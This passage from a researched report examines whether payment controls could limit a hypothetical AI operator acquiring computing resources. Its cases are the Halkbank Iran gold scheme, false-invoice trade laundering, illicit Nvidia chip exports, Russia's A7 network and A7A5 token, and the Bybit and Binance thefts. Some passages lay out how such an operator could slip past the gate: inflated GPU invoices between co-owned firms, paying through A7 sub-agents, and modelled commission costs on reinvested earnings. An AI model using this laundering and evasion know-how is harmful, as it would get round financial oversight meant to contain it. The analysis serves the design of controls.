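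Halkbank also had a narrower argument, based on the appeal court's ruling in *United States v. Atilla*. Sullivan (2020) held that trying to avoid secondary sanctions isn't a crime if the Treasury hasn't yet imposed them. The Treasury never imposed any on Halkbank, and the bank's lawyers said the ruling therefore undermined a case built on the whole $20 billion.

Sullivan nevertheless upheld Atilla's conviction, because sending dollars through American banks for Iran counts as illegally exporting a service from the United States. On the indictment's figures, these transfers made up only about 5% of the money. Lying to the Treasury about the scheme was also a crime, but for most of the $20 billion, Washington's main leverage was the threat to close Halkbank's correspondent accounts, which it didn't carry out.

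### How the case ended

The courts rejected the bank's claims of immunity, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear its last immunity appeal, as Bloomberg's *Halkbank Rejected by US Supreme Court on Criminal Charges* (2025) reported. On 6 March 2026 the Justice Department agreed to drop the case if Halkbank hired an expert to review its compliance. The expert finished the review on 11 May, and the court permanently dismissed all charges on 17 June, according to a note by the law firm Willkie, *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026).

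Unlike BNP Paribas, Halkbank paid no fine and admitted nothing. According to Christensen (2026), the agreement says Turkey was "instrumental" in the 2025 ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, and that settling the Halkbank case was an important part of the diplomacy. Five Democratic senators objected in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Acting AG Blanche re Halkbank* (2026). They pointed out that the bank's promise to keep Iranian transactions out of the American financial system only committed it to obeying existing law. They also asked whether the case would teach foreign banks that they can ignore sanctions if they please the president.

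A government that controls a chokepoint may decide that something else matters more than enforcing the rules. A payment gate for AI would face the same problem if the bank breaking the rules belonged to an important ally.

### How a false price moves money

Trade-based laundering means moving value under cover of trade in goods. The usual guide, a 2020 report by FATF and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, distinguishes it from smuggling because the aim is to move money rather than goods. The methods it describes include charging a false price, billing several times for one shipment, shipping more or less than documented, and misdescribing the goods. Zarrab's supposed food trade used phantom shipments, in which there are no goods. The gold was real, and the lies were about where it was going and for whom.

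Suppose one person secretly owns a company in Brazil and another in Dubai and wants to move money to Dubai. The Brazilian company imports 1,000 pumps from the Dubai company. The pumps are worth $600 each, but the Dubai company bills $1,000 each.

| | Honest invoice | False invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps shipped | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real value | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Invoice and bank payment | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
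| Extra money moved to Dubai | None | $400,000 |

The payment matches the invoice exactly, and because the pumps arrive, a bank that asks for proof of delivery will get it. To move value the other way, the Dubai company could charge too little for the pumps, and the Brazilian company could sell them at their market price and keep the difference.

The cost depends mostly on how false the price is. Let m be the overcharge as a share of the goods' real value, t the import duty, and c the share of the real value that the importer loses on freight, duty and reselling the goods. Ignoring income tax, the cost per dollar moved is

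t + c/m.

An importer who pays a $1 million invoice for 1,000 pumps worth $600 each moves $400,000. With a 5% duty on the overcharge and a 10% loss on the pumps, this costs $80,000, or 20% of the amount moved. If the pumps were worth $100 each, the same invoice would move $900,000 at a cost of about 6%, but a price of $1,000 for a $100 pump is much easier to spot. An importer who needed the pumps anyway pays only the 5% duty on the overcharge.

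### What a bank can know about the goods

In open-account trade, the buyer pays the seller's invoice by bank transfer. A common industry estimate is that about 80% of world trade works this way. The bank may see only the names, the amount and an invoice number. With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay once the seller hands over certain documents, so its staff read the documents, but they don't inspect the goods.

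Customs officers can open a shipment, but they don't see the payment. A gate could release money only when a customs record matches the invoice. That would make phantom shipments harder, because Zarrab would have needed a port authority to confirm 150,000 tons of food. It would do much less about the pumps, since both companies would give customs the same false price. Gold and wheat have public market prices that software could check, but specialised machinery often doesn't. The true value of the goods is therefore another condition that a payer can't prove to a machine, like the purpose of a payment.

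Matching would also delay honest trade. Factories often want a deposit before they start work, weeks or months before there is any customs record. Services never pass through customs, so the gate would have nothing to compare with an inflated bill for consulting or cloud computing.

Which bank does the checks also matters. Halkbank's executives knew their customers far better than any New York bank could, and allegedly used that knowledge to make the forgeries more convincing.

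### Estimating how much money moves this way

In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that trade-based laundering was probably one of the largest forms of money laundering, but that nobody had a reliable figure for its scale.

The best-known large estimates come from comparing two countries' records of the same trade. If Brazil records $100 million of imports from a country that records only $80 million of exports to Brazil, the $20 million gap might reflect false invoices. Global Financial Integrity, a Washington research group, estimated that such gaps totaled about $1.6 trillion for 134 developing countries in 2018.

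Honest trade produces gaps too. Countries usually record exports at their value on leaving port, but include freight and insurance in the value of imports. Goods worth $100 million on departure might therefore enter the buyer's records at $106 million or $110 million. Researchers subtract an allowance for these costs, but on $5 trillion of trade, an error of two percentage points in the allowance changes their estimate by $100 billion.

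The two countries' trade figures can also differ because of timing. If a ship leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter counts the cargo in the old year and the importer counts it in the new one. These differences partly even out over several years, but they can badly distort a single year's figures.

Re-exports probably cause more trouble. Suppose a German company sells machines to a Hong Kong dealer for $10 million, and the dealer sells them on to China for $12 million. Germany records an export to Hong Kong, but China records an import from Germany because the machines were made there. Comparing German and Chinese records would then show $12 million of imports with no matching exports, even though everyone reported honestly.

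In 2016 a report for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggested that South African exporters had hidden $78 billion of gold over 15 years. Critics showed that South Africa had recorded most of the gold in a different category from the one the report used, and UNCTAD later revised the report.

The method also misses fraud in which both companies show customs the same false invoice, as with the pumps, because the two countries' records then agree. Some researchers instead look for shipments priced far outside the normal range for the product. This can catch a $1,000 pump, but it can also flag an honest sale of unusually good pumps.

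Comparing two countries' customs records is more reliable for single shipments, because investigators can ask about the freight and the route. The United States has swapped customs data with partner countries since the 2000s through offices called Trade Transparency Units. GAO found in 2020 that the programme had no strategy for becoming more effective and no way to measure its results. These comparisons can help build a prosecution, but they require records from both countries, which arrive too late to block the transaction.

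### What the gold trade cost

Zarrab charged 0.4% to 0.5% of the money he moved and earned $100 million to $150 million, according to Bloomberg's *Turkish Banker's Lawyers Launch Attack on Trader's Testimony* (2017). His rate was at most half of what Chinese brokers charge Mexican cartels. Iran may have had other costs, such as a poor price for the gold.

The fee had to cover bribes, the bank's charges and running expenses. The indictment puts the bribes at about $70 million to the minister and $8.5 million to Aslan. Together, these bribes equal between half and four-fifths of Zarrab's earnings.

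The scheme was also fast. It reached the "remarkable dimensions" of June 2012 about three months after Zarrab's first approach. Over four years, $20 billion averages more than $400 million a month.

The Halkbank scheme needed a lot of people. Zarrab hired dozens of couriers to carry suitcases of gold on commercial flights. A 20-kilogram suitcase held about $1 million of gold in 2012, so moving $1 billion that way would have taken nearly a thousand trips. In OCCRP's *'The Government Is In on It'*, one courier said that the smuggling had started earlier and involved more people and countries than the jury heard. The scheme also needed exchange houses, trading companies, employees to forge documents, and friends in the bank and the government. Several of these people left evidence, and Zarrab eventually testified against the others.

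Few AI operators could copy this scheme. The low fee depended on moving billions, and somebody moving $5 million couldn't pay $78.5 million in bribes. A small false-invoicing scheme needs only two companies and something to trade, but it costs much more per dollar moved, at 5% to 20%. AI could do some of the clerical work, and would be less likely than Zarrab's staff to make errors such as listing 150,000 tons of cargo on a 5,000-ton boat. It would still need somebody to ship real goods, or a bank that doesn't check for them.

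### Computing equipment bought through intermediaries

In most known cases of AI chips going to China illegally, the buyer wants the chips and pays for real hardware. Under FATF's distinction, this is smuggling rather than trade-based laundering, though it relies on similar false papers. American prosecutors have described the payments in several cases.

In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company, with sending Nvidia chips to China without licences. The company shipped to firms in Singapore and Malaysia that hadn't paid for the goods. The money came from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024.

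That November, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through a company called Janford Realtor, which had never sold any property. The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wires from China. In a larger Texas case, made public in December 2025, Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, funded in part by more than $50 million in wires from China.

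Many of these payments were probably large enough to trigger a gate, but a Chinese company paying an American electronics dealer is usually doing lawful business. The warning sign in the ALX case was that one company paid for the goods and another company, in a different country, received them. The bank knew who had paid, and the export papers listed where the chips were going. A gate would have needed both pieces of information before it released the money. Even then, the mismatch would not have proved wrongdoing, because many honest companies buy through a purchasing office abroad.

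Chips could also serve as cover for moving money. They are small and valuable, and their prices vary so much that someone who owns two companies could have one invoice the other $40,000 for a $25,000 GPU without the price looking strange. A thousand such sales would move $15 million more than the GPUs are worth, and the buying company would still receive the GPUs.

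## Russia after 2022: SWIFT exclusion, cautious banks and the A7A5 token

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies tried to cut large Russian banks off from the world's payment systems. They acted in stages over several years, so it is a little easier to tell which measures reduced trade than it is in Iran's case.

### Which banks lost SWIFT

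On 2 March 2022 the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks, with ten days' notice. The biggest was VTB, Russia's second-largest bank. The others were Bank Otkritie, Novikombank, Promsvyazbank, Bank Rossiya, Sovcombank and the state development bank VEB. The seven held roughly a quarter of Russian banking assets.

The EU left Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank connected to SWIFT because European companies paid for Russian gas and oil through them. Russia supplied around 40% of the EU's imported gas in 2021. In June 2022 the EU disconnected Sberbank and two more banks but again exempted Gazprombank. The exemption protected the trade that earned Russia most of its foreign currency. With energy prices high, Russia had a record current-account surplus that year.

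Sanctions can cut a bank off from SWIFT, but they can also restrict it in other ways. *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023) explains how governments can aim sanctions at the systems that carry international payments. Such sanctions affect a bank's payments whether they are for shares or wheat. The table compares these sanctions with an asset freeze.

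| Measure | What the bank loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| SWIFT exclusion | The standard way to send payment orders | Its foreign accounts and the money in them |
| Loss of correspondent accounts | Payments in that currency through those banks | Its SWIFT connection and accounts elsewhere |
| Asset freeze | The use of money it already holds in that country | Money held in countries that don't join the freeze |

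In February 2022 the United States gave American banks 30 days to close Sberbank's correspondent accounts, but Sberbank stayed on SWIFT until mid-June. For about eleven weeks in between, it could send payment orders abroad but couldn't use them to pay dollars through New York.

The allies also froze about $300 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, roughly half of its reserves. Russia could not move this money because the institutions already holding it obeyed the freeze. A freeze works best when it is unexpected, because an owner who expects one can move the money beforehand.

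Russian imports fell sharply in the spring of 2022 and recovered much of the loss by the end of the year. Nobody can say how much of the fall came from the SWIFT exclusion. *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (2026), a study of what supporting Ukraine cost the countries that did so, groups that year's restrictions on finance, technology and trade with Russian supply cuts and the rush to find other sources of energy. Hundreds of foreign companies also left Russia by choice.

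### The December 2023 order

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an executive order threatening foreign banks with secondary sanctions. A bank that handled significant payments for Russia's military industry could lose its American correspondent accounts or have its assets frozen. In June 2024 the Treasury widened the threat to cover dealings with nearly anyone whose assets it had frozen under its main Russia sanctions, including Sberbank and VTB.

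The order gives better evidence about payment controls than the events of 2022, because it changed the risk for foreign banks without changing much else. Chinese banks reacted within weeks. In February 2024 Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, which many small Russian importers used, stopped serving Russian customers. Larger Chinese banks began asking for more documents and returning more payments, including yuan payments that did not pass through New York.

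The banks also refused a lot of lawful business. A bank in Zhejiang may earn $100 on a payment for machine parts, and it can't easily find out whether the parts will end up in a tractor or a tank. If it could lose all its dollar business over a mistake, it makes sense to refuse both kinds of payment.

China's exports to Russia fell shortly afterwards, according to Chinese customs data. The table compares them with China's exports to the whole world, as a rough guide to what might have happened without the order.

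| Period | Exports to Russia, change on a year earlier | All Chinese exports, change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | −16% | −7.5% |
| April 2024 | −14% | +1.5% |
| Whole of 2024 | +4% | +6% |

China's exports to Russia in March and April 2024 were about $2.7 billion lower than in the same months of 2023, a drop equal to about 2% of the $115.5 billion total for 2024. Growth resumed in the second half of the year, so most of the visible effect lasted around six months.

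This comparison can't prove that the banks caused the drop, because Russian demand for particular goods also matters a lot. In 2025 China's exports to Russia fell by about a tenth, largely because Russia raised its fees on imported cars and dealers there already had too many. Exports to Russia had grown by nearly half in 2023, so comparing 2024 with the previous year may understate how much trade the order prevented.

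The effect was larger for the goods Washington cared about most. The United States and its allies keep a list of "high-priority" items, such as chips and machine tools, that Russia needs for weapons. China's monthly exports of these items to Russia fell from over $600 million in December 2023 to around $300 million the following spring, though the trade didn't stop. December may have been unusually high, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

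Turkey's trade with Russia didn't recover as China's did. Its exports to Russia were about a third lower in the first quarter of 2024 than a year before, and for the full year they fell 21%, from $10.9 billion to about $8.6 billion. Turkish banks do much of their business with Europe and the United States, so they had more to lose than a small Chinese bank near the Russian border. Turkey had also been tightening its controls on goods passing through to Russia, so the banks may not account for the whole drop.

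Banks in the United Arab Emirates closed some Russian accounts and questioned more payments. Trade figures don't reliably show the effect there, because gold and re-exports distort them and Russia stopped publishing detailed customs data in 2022. But in March 2024 Reuters reported that Russian oil companies were waiting up to several months for money from banks in China, Turkey and the Emirates.

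The United States rarely carried out the threat, and most of the effect came from banks that were never punished. It did not sanction Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, one of the first foreign banks it listed for helping Russia evade sanctions, until January 2025, more than a year after the order.

### What the detour cost

Russian importers who couldn't pay directly turned to payment agents, companies that pay the foreign supplier on the importer's behalf. According to press reports in 2024, these agents charged commissions of up to 6% on payments to China. That figure comes from people selling the service, and an importer of children's toys probably paid less than an importer of electronics. An average commission of 3% on everything China sold to Russia in 2024 would come to about $3.5 billion.

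Russian importers also paid more for the goods. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024, the average price of export-controlled products from China rose by 87% for Russia and by 9% for other countries. If the prices started out equal, Russian buyers were paying about 72% more than others by 2024.

Besides payment trouble, that markup reflects the seller's own risk of sanctions, and the average can also rise if Russia buys more expensive versions of a product. Still, a gap of that size suggests that commissions were the smaller part of what Russia paid for restricted technology. The same would probably be true of an AI operator trying to buy chips that the seller isn't supposed to sell.

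### Messages, yuan and netting

Russia and China had both started building alternatives to SWIFT years before 2022. According to IESE Insight, China created its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) after Iran's banks lost access to SWIFT in 2012, and Russia's central bank began work on a message network called SPFS in 2014, when some Western politicians wanted to disconnect Russia over Crimea. CIPS opened in 2015 and SPFS in 2017.

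SPFS let Russian banks keep sending one another payment orders after 2022, so payments inside the country carried on normally. It was much less useful abroad, where about 160 institutions had joined by early 2024, compared with SWIFT's 11,000. Later that year the EU banned its companies abroad from connecting, and the US Treasury warned banks that joining could bring sanctions. A bank that received an order through SPFS could also decline to act on it.

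CIPS settles payments in yuan as well as carrying messages. A Russian bank with a yuan account in China can pay a Chinese supplier without using dollars or going through banks in New York. By November 2025 Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, was claiming that 99.1% of trade between the two countries was in roubles and yuan, according to a news summary reproduced in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), a study of AI forecasting.

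Trading in local currencies works well only if trade is fairly balanced, for the same reason that hawala brokers need money flowing both ways. In 2024 Russia sold China about $129 billion of goods and bought $115.5 billion. By the formula used for the brokers, the imbalance was

(129 − 115.5) / (129 + 115.5) ≈ 6%.

Russian exporters earned about as much from China as Russian importers needed to spend there, so their banks could match them up. India, by contrast, bought about $64 billion from Russia in the year to March 2025 and sold it only about $5 billion, a gap equal to 86% of their total trade. Russian oil companies had earlier built up billions of rupees in Indian banks that they struggled to spend, because few people outside India want rupees and India restricts moving them abroad.

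Matching payments in opposite directions can also avoid most cross-border transfers, as it does for Iran's exchange houses. In April 2025 Reuters reported that several large Russian banks under sanctions had set up a netting system of this kind, known as the "China Track", which used intermediaries in friendly countries.

### A7 and its sub-agents

The best-documented payment agent is A7, a Russian company that Promsvyazbank set up in late 2024 with Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan businessman convicted of fraud. Promsvyazbank, or PSB, is a state bank that serves the defence industry and was among the first seven Russian banks cut off from SWIFT.

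A7 pays foreign suppliers through "sub-agents", companies in other countries with their own bank accounts. MLex's *A7 Network uses 'constellation' of sub-agents to access financial system, US says* reports that there are hundreds of them and that they keep the Russian customer out of the visible payment chain. The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor's Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) adds that they used false trade documents to make the payments look like ordinary business.

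A7 claims to have processed more than 7.5 trillion roubles (about $91.5 billion) by January 2026 and to handle more than 2,000 payments a day. The total equals roughly 13% of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. FinCEN traced much less, a little over $17 billion passing through sub-agents between January 2025 and June 2026, according to *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026). That still averages about $950 million a month, more than the $735 million a month FinCEN suspected in Iran's networks over a similar period.

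The gap between the two totals could mean that A7 exaggerates, that FinCEN missed a lot, or that many payments didn't need a sub-agent. A7 has an obvious reason to exaggerate because it wants customers. It has also estimated that alternative channels carry up to 80% of payments for Russian foreign trade, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network* (2026).

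If A7 had made 2,000 payments on each of 250 working days, its average payment would be about $183,000. It probably made fewer at first, which would raise the average, but even half as many payments would average $366,000. A gate on transfers above $1 million would probably not apply to most of these payments.

In July 2026 a group of US senators wrote in the *A7 Investigation Letter* (2026), from Senator Bennet's office, that A7 was one of several payment mechanisms Russia had set up to buy goods for the war. On 1 October the Treasury sanctioned the whole network as a transnational criminal organisation, and FinCEN proposed banning transfers that involve its sub-agents. The ban would require banks to identify companies that exist mainly to pass as other businesses.

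### From Garantex to A7A5

A7 also has its own stablecoin, A7A5. The Kyrgyz company Old Vector began issuing it for A7 in January 2025. Each token stands for one rouble and is backed by rouble deposits at PSB.

Russian companies mostly don't want to hold A7A5 for long, since few foreign suppliers accept it. They exchange it for USDT, Tether's dollar stablecoin, which is much easier to spend. But Tether can freeze USDT, which is a risk for anyone under sanctions. A7A5 lets its users keep their money in roubles on a blockchain and hold USDT only briefly.

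The token's main market was Grinex, a cryptocurrency exchange. The United States had sanctioned its predecessor, Garantex, in April 2022 for handling money from ransomware and online drug markets. Garantex kept operating for almost three more years, until American, German and Finnish authorities seized its websites in March 2025. US officials believe that Garantex employees set up Grinex, according to Orda.kz's summary of a Financial Times investigation. Garantex customers could recover money they had lost in the seizure by receiving A7A5 on Grinex.

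On 14 August 2025 the United States sanctioned Grinex, Old Vector and A7. The next day somebody deleted nearly 80% of all A7A5 tokens and recreated them in another wallet, which broke their visible link to Grinex. The token has no freeze function, but whoever runs it can evidently destroy tokens and issue new ones, which qualifies the claim that nobody can freeze A7A5.

The EU banned transactions in A7A5 that October. In April 2026 it banned dealings with Russian cryptocurrency companies in general, and in May Britain extended its sanctions to the A7 network and several more exchanges, according to PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*. The EU sanctioned the token's director in July.

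### Why turnover overstates trade

FinCEN counted at least $179.1 billion of A7A5 transactions between February 2025 and June 2026. In August 2026, PSB's chairman, Pyotr Fradkov, gave a total of nearly $140 billion. Both figures are well above what A7 claimed to have processed through all its channels by January 2026.

A blockchain records every transfer of a token, including transfers that don't pay for anything. Suppose a Russian company needs $1 million for a supplier in China. The issuer sends A7A5 worth $1 million to the company's broker, the broker sends it to an exchange, the exchange passes it to a trader who supplies USDT, and the trader returns it to the issuer for roubles. The tokens move four times, so the blockchain shows $4 million of turnover for $1 million of goods. An exchange that moves tokens between its own wallets raises the figure further.

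A7A5 transfers totaled $9.3 billion in the token's first four months on Grinex, although only about $156 million of it existed, Unlock Blockchain reported. On average, each token changed hands about 60 times, or once every two days. Eight wallets made $4.6 billion of these transfers in a repetitive pattern, often during Moscow office hours.

Curtis (2026), of the blockchain analysis firm Crystal Intelligence, uses a better measure in *One wallet now holds 94.5% of A7A5's supply*. The measure counts only net changes in wallet balances, so round trips cancel out. In the three months or so after mid-April 2026, A7A5 wallets received $3.58 billion, but only $0.67 billion of that (19%) changed their balances on net.

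Applying 19% to FinCEN's total would give $34 billion, but the ratio comes from an unusually quiet period and may have been different before. Net flow can also overstate trade. In May somebody gathered about $440 million of A7A5 into a new wallet, and Curtis thinks the same operator controls that wallet and the earlier ones. If the $0.67 billion includes this transfer, up to two-thirds of it was the operator moving its own tokens.

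The flow of USDT through Grinex is a closer measure of what Russian companies wanted, because they could spend USDT abroad. Global Ledger, another analytics firm, counted $3.63 billion coming in and $3.66 billion going out between 6 March and 14 August 2025. Adding the two would count the same dollars twice, so the exchange supplied at most the outflow, about $690 million a month.

| What somebody counted | Period | Amount |
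|---|---|---|
| All A7A5 transactions (FinCEN) | February 2025 to June 2026 | at least $179.1 billion |
| Payments A7 claims, all channels | Up to January 2026 | $91.5 billion |
| Payments through sub-agents (FinCEN) | January 2025 to June 2026 | over $17 billion |
| USDT leaving Grinex (Global Ledger) | March to August 2025 | $3.66 billion |
| A7A5 in existence (Curtis) | July 2026 | $475 million |

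Converted to a yearly rate, the figure in the fourth row is about 1% of Russia's foreign trade. The figure in the first row is equal to almost a fifth of that trade, so judging the danger from it would overstate how much trade the token carried.

### How the token collapsed

The American sanctions of August 2025 reduced Grinex's business but did not end it. Over the next three months, its combined USDT inflows and outflows averaged $471 million a month, about 65% less than before. A7A5 itself recovered, and Curtis found that its monthly net flow peaked at $2.37 billion in March 2026.

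On 16 April 2026 Grinex reported a theft of $13 million to $15 million, less than 1% of one month's flow, and closed. Net flow fell to $68 million in June, down 97% from March. The theft led to a larger fall than sanctions from three governments had.

Elliptic, a third analytics firm, attributes more of the decline to sanctions. It found that average daily volume had dropped 96% from a peak in July 2025, according to 24 Kanal (2026), a Ukrainian news outlet. It also cited Russia's central bank, which had made it harder to buy A7A5 with bank cards. Both accounts could be partly right, since the timing suggests that losing Grinex caused the final collapse, and sanctions may explain why no other large exchange took its place.

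*Enhancing the EU Response to Crypto-Enabled Sanctions Circumvention*, by the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that enforcement should concentrate here. "Tokens are easy to create", but they are useful only if people can exchange them for money that others accept. The Grinex thief, for example, has left about $4.4 million of A7A5 connected with the theft untouched since April. Nobody has frozen it, but a legitimate exchange would refuse to take it.

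The collapse doesn't seem to have hurt A7's payments much. In January 2026 A7 claimed more than 2,000 payments a day. In August, four months after Grinex closed, Fradkov claimed up to 2,000 a day and 15,000 regular customers, in a report carried by Euronext. Judging by these figures, which are the company's own, A7 could manage without the token. Most of its business is with Asia, mainly China, where it can use sub-agents' bank accounts and netting.

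The token's operators also haven't abandoned it. Almost all of the supply is in one wallet, where it reportedly earns 13% to 14% a year in new tokens. They can start using it again whenever they find an exchange.

### Could a private operator do the same?

Russia's biggest advantage is that it sells things other countries need. Oil brings in yuan every day, and those yuan pay for imports. A Chinese bank that refuses Russian payments creates problems for Chinese refineries and car makers, so officials in Beijing have a reason to make sure some bank accepts those payments. Nobody has a comparable reason to help an AI operator that has $5 million.

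The Russian government can also set up institutions that a private operator can't. It owns the bank that holds the token's reserves. It has made exporters sell foreign currency to importers, and it can protect a company's managers from foreign police, which matters a lot given Zarrab's arrest in Miami. In October 2026, two weeks after the Treasury sanctioned the A7 network, Russia's finance minister, energy minister and a first deputy prime minister took seats on A7's supervisory council.

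But a private operator wouldn't have to build A7 to use it. The US Treasury says its customers have included ransomware criminals, Hamas and Iran's central bank, so it doesn't serve only Russian importers. One sub-agent received nearly $140 million from people involved in shipping Iranian oil. A payment of around $200,000 or $300,000 for a dozen GPUs would look normal.

The commission would matter far more to such an operator than to Russia. Russian importers pay it once, on goods they mean to sell or use, and can pass it on to customers, while someone trying to build up resources quickly has to pay it every time they reinvest. The operator in the earlier example rents servers, reinvests the earnings every 30 days and doubles the money in 300 days, which requires growth of 7.2% a round. With a commission of c on each round, the money grows by a factor of 1.072(1 − c) each round instead.

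| Commission | Time to double |
|---|---|
| None | 300 days |
| 1% | about 350 days |
| 3% | about 535 days |
| 6% | more than 7 years |

A three-day hold on every payment lengthened the same operator's doubling time to only 330 days. When profit margins are thin, a gate that pushes operators onto an expensive route can therefore slow them much more than one that makes them wait. But at 50% growth a round, a 3% commission adds only about four days to a 51-day doubling time. An operator who earns cryptocurrency and can spend it directly on computing power would rarely need to pay the commission.

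## The Bybit and Binance thefts: freezing stolen cryptocurrency

Someone who keeps money in cryptocurrency can avoid banks, but the companies that issue stablecoins can still freeze some of it. Two large thefts suggest how much. On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, nearly all of it in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.4 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, roughly half of it in stablecoins. Issuers and others froze about 3% of the money stolen from Bybit and 42% to 44% of the money stolen from Binance.

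The FBI blames both thefts on a group of North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) and TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) also attribute the Binance theft to that group. North Korea denies involvement, and no court has convicted anyone. Most of the published figures on the Binance theft come from these two firms and a third, Elliptic. All three work from the same public ledgers, but they sell tracing services, so they have a reason to make stolen cryptocurrency look traceable.

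### Valid signatures again

As in the Bangladesh Bank theft, the systems that moved the money received valid orders. At Bybit, the hackers tampered with a wallet supplier's software, and employees who thought they were approving a routine transfer signed a transaction that gave the hackers control of a wallet. At Binance, the attackers submitted valid signed authorisations that let one of the exchange's "hot" wallets (online wallets for daily business) run the attackers' code, which they used to empty the wallet. Other Binance wallets appeared to send their money through ordinary signed transfers.

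The attackers used an Ethereum feature that lets an account hand over control to a program. This made the theft harder to stop, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026), which summarises Binance's incident report. Binance could suspend normal withdrawals, but the attackers' permissions kept working until the exchange revoked them.

A blockchain checks that the signature is valid and the account has the money, much as Fedwire's software does. If nobody can freeze a currency later, any further check has to happen in the owner's wallet before the transfer. If the wallet had waited a day before accepting a new program, Binance might have had time to notice this one.

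### Why some tokens have an off switch

A stablecoin such as Tether's USDT or Circle's USDC is a program on a blockchain that records how many tokens each address holds. When a holder sends tokens, the program lowers one balance and raises another. The issuer's special powers over the program include putting an address on a blocklist, which leaves the tokens there visible but prevents them from being moved. The issuer also holds the dollars that back the tokens and can refuse to pay them out.

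Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them. Thousands of computers keep each currency's ledger under shared rules, which allow any transfer with a valid signature. To block a thief, the people running most of these computers would have to agree to change the rules. Ethereum's users did this in 2016, after someone took about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. The change took about a month and split the currency in two. They had that long only because the fund's code stopped the thief from withdrawing the ether sooner, whereas the Bybit thieves could move theirs immediately.

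A company closely linked to a currency may not be able to freeze it either. Ripple has long been associated with XRP, but after the Binance theft it could not freeze 233 million XRP, worth about $296 million. It did freeze some of its own dollar stablecoin, RLUSD.

Ether is also easier to seize when it is on a secondary network. The Security Council of Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, used its emergency powers to move 8,426 ether out of the Binance attacker's wallet without the attacker's signature.

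### The first four hours

Accounts differ on when the Binance theft began. Chainalysis puts the first transfers at around 20:20 UTC, while Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) says most of the money left within about 20 minutes, starting at 20:05. The table follows TRM Labs' timeline, as Novaknown reports it.

| Time (UTC) | Minutes after the main sweep | Who acted | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
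| 21:01 | 37 | Tether | 971.1 million USDT |
| 21:04 | 40 | Circle | 823 million USDC |
| 22:01 | 97 | Ripple | 40.5 million RLUSD |
| 22:10 | 106 | World Liberty Financial | 27.8 million USD1, another dollar stablecoin |
| 00:08 | 224 | Arbitrum's Security Council | Ether and Arbitrum's own tokens worth about $30 million |

Tether froze about 1.77 billion USDT by 00:30. Chainalysis says freezes had started "by" 21:14, which fits this timeline. Weeks and Kharif (2026) report in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion in 30 minutes, but they are probably counting from a later starting point.

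Ripple's extra hour of delay seems to have mattered. The attackers sold 48 million RLUSD before Ripple acted, so it froze only 46% of the RLUSD whose fate is known.

Tether and Circle acted after requests from Binance and the US government. This was unusually quick for Circle, which until recently had frozen tokens only after a court order. If it had waited for one, the attackers might have had time to sell much of the $823 million. Tether has been less predictable, sometimes leaving suspicious tokens alone and sometimes freezing them indefinitely. The two companies' main tokens make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation, according to Weeks and Kharif, so the companies' policies largely determine how effective stablecoin freezes can be.

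Other issuers may have no wish to help. The people behind Russia's A7A5, for example, built it for customers under sanctions.

### Why the totals differ

| Who counted | When | Stolen | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | 29 October, 23:35 UTC | $6.3 billion | $2.54 billion | 40% |
| TRM Labs | 30 October, 00:30 UTC | $6.36 billion | $2.7 billion | 42% |
| Chainalysis | 30 October | $6.4 billion | $2.8 billion | 44% |
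| Elliptic | 3 November | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion | 44% |

The last row comes from Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026), and Novaknown collected the frozen amounts in the first three rows. The frozen totals rose partly because companies were still freezing tokens. Pricing bitcoin and ether at slightly different moments, or including different wallets, could easily explain the 2% difference between the estimates of the amount stolen. TRM Labs counted transfers on ten blockchains, and Elliptic traced movements on eleven.

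The overall share depends on how much of the haul had an issuer and how much of that part the issuers caught. By TRM's count, issuers froze about $2.66 billion in stablecoins. Another $730 million or so got away, at least for a time, mostly because the attackers sold it or put it into lending platforms. On these figures, stablecoins made up about 53% of the haul and issuers caught about 78% of them:

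0.53 × 0.78 ≈ 0.41

Arbitrum's council and rounding account for the remaining percentage point.

Very little of the cryptocurrency stolen from Bybit was in a form that stablecoin issuers could freeze, so even an instant response would have saved little. Novaknown concludes that the issuers' response doesn't explain the difference between the two cases. That is mostly right, although Circle's decision not to wait for a court probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars at Binance.

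### Frozen money and returned money

Freezing stolen money keeps it from the thief but doesn't return it to the owner. On 23 November, the U.S. Department of Justice said in *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) that the government had helped with the "freezing, seizing, and/or the return" of over $2.9 billion, but it didn't give an amount for each category. On 22 November, Radar Digital reported in *Binance hack* (2026) that Binance would not confirm how much it had got back.

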